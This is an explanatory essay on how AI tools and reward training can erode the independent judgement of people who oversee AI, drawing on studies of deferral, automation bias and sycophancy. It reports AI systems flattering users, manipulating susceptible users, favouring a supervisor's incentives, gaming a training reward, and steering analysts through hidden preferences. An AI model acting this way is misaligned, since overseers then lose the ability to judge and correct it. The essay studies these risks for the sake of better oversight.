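# When AI systems shape the attitudes of the people meant to oversee them

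## The people who oversee AI and the tools that act on them

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, in that an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. An overseer, or reviewer, is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's work and who can correct, reject or stop it. The developer is the company that builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and usually employs the overseer.

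Overseers increasingly work with AI tools of their own. Some of these tools give advice or send prompts, while others score the overseer's performance or infer her mood. Any of them can change how she judges the AI she is supposed to check. Oversight independence means that neither the AI system nor anyone who gains if the system is approved shapes the overseer's judgement of it.

### Who oversees AI

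The most familiar overseers are professionals who sign off a machine's draft, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They also describe systemic oversight, in which developers follow a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold several roles. The radiologist uses the tool to reach a diagnosis and also oversees it, and those duties can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them.

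Annotators label data or rate a model's answers. In pre-annotation, an AI system proposes the labels and people accept or correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a typical pre-annotation task, in which workers checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Labels like these often become training data, so an error an annotator lets through can reappear in the next model.

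Operators supervise AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise agents daily or weekly. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct.

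Safety and evaluation staff at AI developers test models before release, read logs of what agents have done and help decide whether a system is fit to use. They too hand parts of the work to AI agents. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that an AI system's leanings could determine decisions in research meant to keep AI safe.

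### What an overseer needs

An overseer has to know the system, see what it is doing, have the power to change the outcome and be willing to use that power. Sterz and colleagues group the first two conditions under "epistemic access", which means that the overseer knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it. "Causal power" means that her action makes a real difference, so a disconnected stop button does not provide it. They also require self-control, including the ability to keep attention on a dull task, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Someone who meets every condition except the last is morally responsible for the result but is not an effective overseer.

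Attitudes most directly affect people's willingness to oversee AI. A reviewer has little reason to spend ten minutes contesting a system if she thinks it is nearly always right or that her objections will have no effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors doubted that their feedback mattered, and a redesigned interface did not remove that doubt. The doubt was partly justified, because the organisers updated the model with the tutors' feedback only once.

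Attitude may also affect what a reviewer notices. Beck and colleagues tested 2,784 annotators and found that opinions about AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did, and that sceptics caught errors more reliably. The researchers measured those opinions a week beforehand and did not try to change them, so the result is a correlation. It is a reason to test whether making reviewers fonder of AI would make them miss more errors, but it does not establish that it would.

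Faas and colleagues use Baum and Laux's distinction between overseers who judge a case independently of the system and those who rely partly on the system's account of the case. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a file belongs to the second group, however sceptical she is, because she has nothing to compare the summary with.

### Monitoring, nudging and persuasion

Tools can act on an overseer by three routes.

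Monitoring is collecting data about a worker's conduct, output or mood in a way that can change how she works. A supermarket cashier who knows that the till counts her items per minute will tend to hurry, even if no manager mentions it. Here the term refers to software that can influence people by tracking them, though researchers on oversight also use it for a person watching an AI system.

A nudge is a prompt, default, label or target that makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others. For example, a card reader nudges customers when it highlights a 15 per cent tip but still lets them choose zero.

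Persuasion changes what a person believes or chooses through argument, emotional appeal or selective use of information. An online shop's chatbot persuades when it explains why the more expensive washing machine will pay for itself, and perhaps leaves out the machine's repair record. Current systems are good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links their advantage to the volume of information they deliver in a conversation, which is more than a busy listener can check.

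Ruth, an invented loan reviewer, meets all three in one day. At her bank, an AI tool recommends a decision on each application, and she signs or overrides it. In the morning the tool recommends a loan to a bakery. Ruth notices that a third of the bakery's income comes from one contract that ends in spring, and she types in her doubt. The tool replies with four paragraphs on the owner's repayment record, default rates in the trade and similar loans that went well. All of this may be true, but it doesn't address the contract, and Ruth approves the loan without an answer to her doubt.

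Before lunch she opens her dashboard, which shows her override rate, the share of AI outputs she rejects or changes. It is 11 per cent, shown in amber beside a team average of 6. Nobody has told her to lower it, but overriding requires a written reason while approving takes one click, and she approves the AI's output on the next borderline file. The dashboard gets its figures from monitoring and nudges her by how it presents them, so a single screen can combine two routes.

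In the afternoon Ruth writes to a colleague that the tool keeps misreading seasonal income. The bank uses sentiment analytics, software that infers workers' moods or attitudes from messages, surveys, voice or faces. The software scores her week as negative, and her manager kindly asks whether everything is all right. Ruth stops putting complaints about the tool in writing. Gaube and colleagues describe front-line overseers passing warnings up to the developers who can repair a system, but Ruth's warnings no longer reach them. She still has the same formal authority to reject any loan.

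### Influence with and without intent

The tool's maker might have instructed it to defend its recommendations, because fewer overrides make the product look better. Or training on users' ratings might have favoured long, confident replies without anyone intending it. Ruth would read the same four paragraphs in either case.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested deliberate influence by giving AI advisers a hidden objective to steer people towards a worse option in ordinary decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the published version, reports that the 233 participants had roughly five to eight times higher odds of preferring the inferior option after talking to such an adviser than after talking to a neutral one. More than three quarters still called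 the adviser helpful. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), reports that participants rated the neutral and steering advisers about equally for soundness. The participants were members of the public, not overseers.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) documents unintended influence. AI models that reported to a human supervisor inside an organisation tilted their recommendations towards that supervisor's incentives, such as a bonus target, at the organisation's expense. No one had told them to favour the supervisor, and they did so despite explicit instructions to be objective. Overseers are often in the supervisor's position, so an AI system may tend to please the person who evaluates it. A rule against deliberate manipulation would not cover this case, because no one has deliberately manipulated anyone.

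### Automation bias, persuasion and deferral

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. It can occur without the machine giving any argument. If Ruth sees "approve" and signs without opening the file, she has accepted the recommendation without forming a view of the bakery. If she reads the four paragraphs and comes to believe the loan is safe, the tool has persuaded her. Getting her to open the file would help with automation bias, but it might do little about persuasion, since she had already read the file when she was persuaded.

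Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias grows most easily around systems that work well. People can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, and months without a bad outcome lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Researchers can measure the bias strictly by recording a person's judgement before they see the machine's output, then counting the cases in which a wrong output overturns a correct judgement, as the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of the bias in settings including medical diagnosis, and says the bias varies in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

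Deferral is a wider concept. It means letting the AI's preference settle a decision that is formally one's own, and it can happen even when no answer is wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent keep the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst faced several choices between two defensible methods, and without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which method their agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Counting errors could not have revealed this, because both methods were sound. The researchers leave open whether the agents persuaded the analysts or the analysts simply went along.

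### Kinds of evidence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is a theoretical paper about an AI system that can only give advice. The system's answers lead its user to stop second-guessing it, and its effect on the world grows as that happens. So even if a safety check at launch finds that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do. The argument rests on stated assumptions and identifies a mechanism to look for, but only measurement can show how quickly real users stop second-guessing.

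Randomised experiments can show cause because they assign versions of a tool by chance, but their results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave crowdworkers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, whereas all four that found no bias gave specialists work that suited them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares groups directly. On easy identification tasks, cadets at the United States Military Academy had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice, against 18.2 per cent for the general public. Expertise and training seem to offer some protection against plain errors, but the analysts' 86 per cent suggests that they offer much less where both options are defensible.

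Observed work sessions and field studies record what people do with real tools on real tasks, but they usually involve few people and no comparison group. Reported deployments are accounts by employers, vendors or journalists of systems already in use. They can show that a practice exists, but they rarely show how common it is or how it affects anyone's judgement.

Company data offer scale and access that outsiders lack. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and examined their use of its coding agent, Claude Code. In a separate analysis, Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions and checked the labels against automatic records; more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code showed code changes. Such records can confirm that code changed, but not that a person read it carefully. The company also chooses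 what to publish. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI, as surveys do, gives an incomplete picture of its influence. In the trial with the coin flips, only 15 per cent of analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

Research on workplace monitoring and sentiment analytics mostly concerns workers in general. This includes research on emotion AI, whose developers claim it can detect emotion from faces, voices or body signals. Such research can show how people behave when software scores them, which is a separate question from whether a reviewer under the same scrutiny passes more faulty AI output.

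Few studies examine AI oversight staff. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe research on oversight as mostly conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, found that little was known about how specialists experience the work. Their participants checked an AI grader for 20 minutes in a workshop. The interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the same company as the researchers, and the three months with eight tutors come closer to real oversight, but neither study tested whether a tool had changed an overseer's opinion of the AI. Most of what researchers know about such influence comes from studies of crowdworkers, professionals using AI for their own tasks, and employees under surveillance, none of whom were deciding whether to halt a model.

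## The conflict of interest when an AI system influences its reviewer

A conflict of interest exists when a person judging something depends on a party that gains from a particular verdict. Auditors are a familiar example, since the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. An overseer of AI depends on the system and its developer for much of her information, which comes from the system's own explanations, confidence scores and summaries, or from other software the developer sells. Her verdicts can drift when a party that gains from her leniency can also influence how strict she is.

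### What each party gains

A developer earns money when customers buy its system and renew the contract. Overrides count against the system at renewal, because a bank will ask why it pays for recommendations that its own reviewer keeps rejecting. In consumer products, too, approval is linked to continued use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied people who used Meta's chatbot and could mark a reply with a heart. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-down marks went with 7 per cent lower odds. These are correlations among members of the public, but they explain why a company would watch approval closely.

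The deployer pays for the reviewer's time and for the extra work after each rejection, so it saves money when she works fast and rejects little. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people recruited online judge whether a given theme was present in a set of words. Those who saw an AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who explored the evidence with software that gave no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Based on those figures, a deployer would choose the recommendation. But the recommendation also led people to require less evidence before they declared a theme present, an effect that the time and accuracy figures did not show.

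Employers can also steer reviewers directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* describes assistants that a company can customise to guide its staff, and warns that a target can displace the aim behind it. If a bank wants sound lending but rewards quick sign-off, its reviewers will prioritise speed. The bank also has an interest in careful review because it bears the loss on a bad loan, but that loss may come years later and fall on a different department from the one that saved on review.

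The model has no invoice to send. It "gains" only in the sense that training shifts it towards whatever scores well, and the score often depends on approval. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple case from Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

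0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training favours showing it whenever *p* is above 25 per cent. The model that Cursor trained in this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. Programmers probably got a better tool. Still, correctness appears nowhere in the formula, and it affects the score only when the programmer notices an error. If programmers became less careful, *p* would rise and so would the score, with no improvement in the code.

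### How approval shapes the next model

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how approval and training can reinforce each other. An agent proposes a plan, and a tired overseer approves it because the explanation reads fluently. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The next model produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. The overseer then looks less closely and approves faster, and her approvals go back into training. They write that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". The position paper presents the loop as a possibility that follows from how companies train and evaluate agents. The loop needs only a difference between what people approve and what they would approve after careful checking, so it can arise even if no developer intends to tire reviewers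 out.

The mathematics of training shows how far it can amplify a modest preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training moves the main model towards answers with a high predicted reward. In the idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

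A hypothetical agent glosses over a doubt in 30 per cent of its reports and states it in the rest. Reviewers comparing the two kinds of report prefer the one that glosses over the doubt 73 per cent of the time, which gives it one extra point of reward in the most common version of the method. With β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of glossing over the doubt by about 2.72, raising the share of such reports from 30 to 54 per cent. A second round with the same reviewers raises it to 76 per cent.

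Training on approval can make a model more or less likely to agree with a user's error. Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing such an error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Training on approval therefore improves a model where raters recognise and value corrections. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, as an overseer does when she uses an agent for her own work and approves its steps.

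Researchers had described this incentive for years. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few susceptible users but behaved properly with everyone else. The best-known experiment of that period, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), has held up less well. The paper reported that training made models more convincing without making them more correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the source stories so short that more than 85 per cent of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. When they restored the full stories in one of the settings and made some smaller changes, training made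 the answers more accurate. They still accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they think it matters more for feedback from users than for feedback from paid annotators.

User feedback has since had this effect in products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to its training rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal probably helped weaken the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some of the company's expert testers, who were acting as overseers, had said before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

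At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model partly on heart reactions from users. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training produced farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts but didn't help the user. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal.

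Reviewers' approvals can feed back into a model even if the developer never trains on their clicks. The developer can build several versions and release the one that customers approve most often. Han and colleagues found that, over ten versions, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and they recommend using the prediction, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. This feedback is absent only if reviewers' approvals affect neither training nor the choice of version. The developer and deployer would still gain from leniency in that case, but the model would not get better at producing it.

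### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

The reviewer also gets less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less able she is to take over in the rare, difficult cases that the machine leaves to her. For example, Ruth, the loan reviewer, has spent a year checking the tool's recommendations without assessing a seasonal business from scratch, which is the kind of business the tool gets wrong.

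Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking prolonged AI use to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and programmers' accounts of approving prompt after prompt until they stop reading them. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise while a long plan is still running. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

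Their evidence only partly supports the diagnosis. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or code, some of it is self-reported, and few of the studies follow reviewers over time. Checking can also build skill. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models improved with practice. The danger is probably greatest where faults are rare and the reviewer seldom learns whether she was right, because she then gets little practice or correction.

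### A thousand outputs

An invented example shows how influence on a reviewer can change her rejection rates. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. At first the reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the faulty outputs and 10 per cent of the sound ones. After some months with a persuasive tool and a dashboard that displays her overrides, she rejects 60 per cent of the faulty outputs and 6 per cent of the sound ones.

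| | Before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected | 40 | 30 |
| Faulty outputs approved | 10 | 20 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 95 | 57 |
| All rejections | 135 | 87 |
| Approval rate | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Rejections that were justified | 30% | 34% |

Managers who watch the approval rate see it improve by almost five points while the number of missed faults doubles. Managers who track the share of correct decisions might not notice the problem either, because that share also rises. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, and the reviewer now judges more of the sound ones correctly. A larger share of her rejections are also justified. Managers can see the loss only in the count of missed faults, which the organisation cannot produce unless it has another way of knowing which outputs were faulty.

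Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty, can separate a change in how well this reviewer detects faults from a change in how readily she rejects outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the share of faulty outputs she rejects and *F* the share of sound ones she rejects, and let *z* convert a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve. Her ability to tell faulty from sound outputs is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and her threshold for rejecting is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. In the example, *d*′ falls from 2.12 to 1.81, so she tells them apart less well, and *c* rises from 0.22 to 0.65, so she needs stronger evidence before she rejects an output. A dashboard that only made her more reluctant to reject outputs would raise *c* without changing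 *d*′.

### When the replies to the argument hold

The same table could show an improvement. Some reviewers reject too much, and this one now makes 38 fewer wrong rejections but misses 10 more faults. She has improved if a missed fault costs less than 3.8 times as much as a wrong rejection. Suppose a wrong rejection costs the bank £100 for a second review. If a missed fault costs £300, the change saves £800 overall. If it costs £5,000, the change loses £46,200. The best threshold also depends on how common faults are, because a reviewer should need stronger evidence to reject when nearly everything she sees is sound. An organisation can therefore defend the change this way if it has measured both kinds of error and knows what each costs. In the example nobody had done this, and the tool and the dashboard moved her threshold without the bank ever deciding where it should be.

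Another reply is that advice from a good system improves decisions. Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, provide solid support for this claim. They built an AI fact-checker and recruited people online to check 1,918 sentences, so the participants were reviewing AI output, though they were not trained fact-checkers. Individuals judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly, and the AI checker judged 87.7 per cent correctly. When the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the remaining 280, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

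When the tool showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence as well as search results, people relied on it too much. Jain and colleagues also found that, once the raters had practised, the search results no longer helped and the more leading kinds of help did harm. Doctors face a similar problem. In the experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who saw a list of AI-suggested treatments moved towards those treatments, and the size of the move did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. On average, a good adviser helps people who respond this way, but they have little protection when it is wrong.

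Good advice is therefore a sound defence when it gives the reviewer evidence she can check and the adviser is unlikely to repeat the mistakes in the output. Jain and colleagues' checker searched the web for evidence on sentences another model had written, whereas Ruth's tool produces arguments for its own recommendation. If the tool failed to account for the bakery's expiring contract when making the recommendation, it will probably fail to do so again when defending it.

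The strongest commercial counterargument is that developers lose when faults get through. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model within days of launch and called the decision to release it wrong. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply this argument to Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into training rewards, and the post argues that real users trying to get work done are "less forgiving" than a simulated test. It also reports that the model found a way to score well without doing better work. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the pattern through monitoring and changed the reward.

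Both companies could correct themselves because the faults appeared quickly and the companies could trace them to the model. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but a bad loan may take two years to default, and by then few people will ask which version of the tool recommended it or why Ruth approved it. If the tool turned down a good applicant, the bank may never find out. A developer's fear of losing customers protects against faults that customers can see, but much less against faults that only the overseer, whose judgement has changed, was in a position to catch.

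### Warranted trust and induced trust

A rise in approval may also mean that the system has improved and the reviewer has noticed. Telling this apart from influence requires finding out what caused her trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, meaning its actual ability to do what people rely on it to do. The paper gives the example of a polished screen. Well-funded developers tend to make both better screens and better models, so the two often go together, but the screen does not make the model's predictions more accurate. A user who trusts the model because of the screen will keep trusting it even if its accuracy falls.

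Trust of that kind is induced by the system's manner or presentation and does not depend on how well the system works. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for it by measuring how much people trust the system, changing its real quality, and measuring their trust again. Ruth's bank could run a weaker version of the tool on 200 old applications whose outcomes it already knows. If she overrides the weaker version more often, her trust depends at least partly on quality. If her override rate stays the same, the bank can't rely on her approval to detect a decline. The same test works for distrust, since a reviewer who rejects just as many outputs after a real improvement isn't responding to quality either.

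An AI system can induce the right level of trust in its reviewer, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Ruth may trust a good tool exactly as much as it deserves because she likes its patient tone. Her approvals will then be right until the tool gets worse, and she won't be able to tell from its tone that it has.

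A system can argue for trust without making that trust suspect. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. They acknowledge that real conversations often mix the two, and that rational persuasion can still do harm when the listener lacks an important fact. Even if every sentence in the tool's four paragraphs about the bakery was true, they would have read the same whether the big contract ended in spring or ran for ten more years. They could not help Ruth tell a safe loan from a dangerous one, so the confidence they gave her was induced.

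Warranted trust can also go out of date. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. A programmer who checked the model's work closely last month and came to trust it has good evidence about a version she no longer uses.

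## Randomised experiments on reviewers of AI work

An analyst who agrees with her AI agent may have adopted its view, or she may have held the same view already. Researchers can seldom tell which from records of ordinary work, but they can find out by choosing at random what an agent recommends, or how they label a piece of work, and measuring whether people's judgements vary with that choice.

Two randomised trials from 2026 recruited people who sign off work for a living. One used professional data analysts, and the other used managers in finance and human resources. They weren't recruited for holding a post overseeing AI, but they did the same task as an overseer. They reviewed work that came, or supposedly came, from an AI system and decided whether to endorse it.

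### Four choices and a coin

Herdagdelen and colleagues gave their 50 analysts the same job for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory service that about 40 per cent of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 per cent, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts used Claude Code to work with data the researchers had made up. Each analyst submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a range of uncertainty around it and a recommendation.

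Each analyst had to make four choices to produce an estimate. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), lists the options and how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
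| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change over time in each group | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that joined | The whole membership | 81% |

Farms that join an advisory service may be better run to begin with, so simply comparing them with other farms would overstate the service's effect. An analyst can reasonably address this in two ways. She can compare how much each group's productivity changed after the service began, which cancels out any lasting difference between the groups but assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Or she can compare the groups' productivity directly and adjust for the differences she has data on, which goes wrong if an unmeasured difference also affects productivity.

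These choices could decide the recommendation. Suppose small farms gain 6 per cent from the service and large farms gain 1 per cent. Four farms in five are small, but the large ones grow 70 per cent of the crop. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5 per cent and the service passes the board's test. If farms are weighted by production, the gain is 2.5 per cent and it fails. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what a typical member gains and the second what the cooperative gains as a whole.

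A coin flip picked an option for the agent to favour. Hidden instructions then told the agent to treat this preference as its own opinion, raise it when the work reached that point, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade lying, inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, and they allowed the agent to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. A fifth flip determined whether the agent leaned towards extending the service or ending it.

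A coin flip is unrelated to an analyst's training or taste, so before the work began, analysts whose agents favoured yield per hectare should on average have liked that measure as much as analysts whose agents favoured the alternative. If the first group then chose it far more often, the agents caused the difference.

The researchers' main measure captures that gap. For a choice between options A and B, let *a* be the share of analysts who choose A when their agent favours A, and let *b* be the share who choose A when their agent favours B. The effect of the agent's preference is *a* − *b*. If the coin splits the analysts evenly, the share who agree with their agent is

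½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*),

so the 86 per cent agreement reported in the trial corresponds to an effect of 72 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points.

If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the agents settled about 72 per cent of the decisions, somewhat fewer than the 86 per cent reported in headlines about AI control. In those 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, she would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin happened to match it in about 14, which accounts for the difference between the two figures.

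### How the analysts came to agree

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent gave its view before the analyst did in 77 per cent of decisions. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a discussion to stay close to the first number or proposal offered. This happened even though the agent was honest. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the researchers describe its influence as "making the case for only one option".

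Having a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases an analyst had taken a side before the agent did. When the agent disagreed, 60 per cent switched, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. The sample is small, but the comparison is fair because disagreement was assigned by coin flip. 新智元 retells one of these cases from an account by Tamkin. An analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's main choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

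About 65 per cent of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test on working out cause and effect from data. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. Expertise clearly did not make the analysts immune, but it may still help a little, since a trial of 50 people can detect only large differences of this sort.

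The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending it, and when it leaned the other way, 36 per cent did. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. Each side had roughly 25 analysts, so one person changing her mind would move a percentage by about 4 points, and the trial could not measure an effect of this size precisely. The researchers also tested whether analysts would recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate if the agent favoured it. The analysts did so 23 points more often, but that too could be chance (*p* = 0.110).

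The agent could still influence the recommendation through the estimate it had already shaped, because the board's threshold left an analyst little room for judgement once she had an estimate. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Guessing from the options the agent had favoured on the four earlier choices alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should be repeated on new participants, but the reasoning behind it is straightforward. Earlier decisions may largely settle the final one, so a reviewer who guards only the final decision may still be influenced.

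### What the explanations left out

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over its rival. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. Seventy-seven per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent in at least one answer.

The second figure is easy to overinterpret. An analyst asked why she weighted farms equally will naturally give a reason about farms, and that reason may be sound no matter who first thought of it. The analysts were not hiding anything, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. The agent made its case openly and the analysts read it, so the result doesn't fit well with subliminal manipulation, to which Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, likened it. However, the analysts did not know that the case had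 been chosen at random, and none of them suspected it.

The figures show that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgement. Just over half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The researchers also asked the analysts to rate their confidence from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking their professional reputation). Those who had followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. An auditor reading the reports would find good reasons, stated with normal confidence, and could not tell which analysts had considered the alternative. Turner proposes a stricter standard, under which analysts sign an analysis only if they can explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices would affect the conclusion. An analyst who has heard only one side argued will struggle with the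 second part.

### How much the trial proves

The trial shows that analysts deferred to the agent, but not that this led them into error, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view on weighting loses nothing by taking a competent colleague's suggestion, and the same may be true of an agent's suggestion. Any harm must come from something other than a wrong answer in a single report.

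One possible source is many people deferring to the same system. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If a hundred teams use that agent, their reports will tend to agree, and readers may mistake the agreement for a hundred independent confirmations. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about such false consensus particularly in AI safety reviews. The other is the conflict of interest. Someone who wanted the advisory service to survive could look up which measures favour it and instruct the agent accordingly, and the analysis could still contain no false statements.

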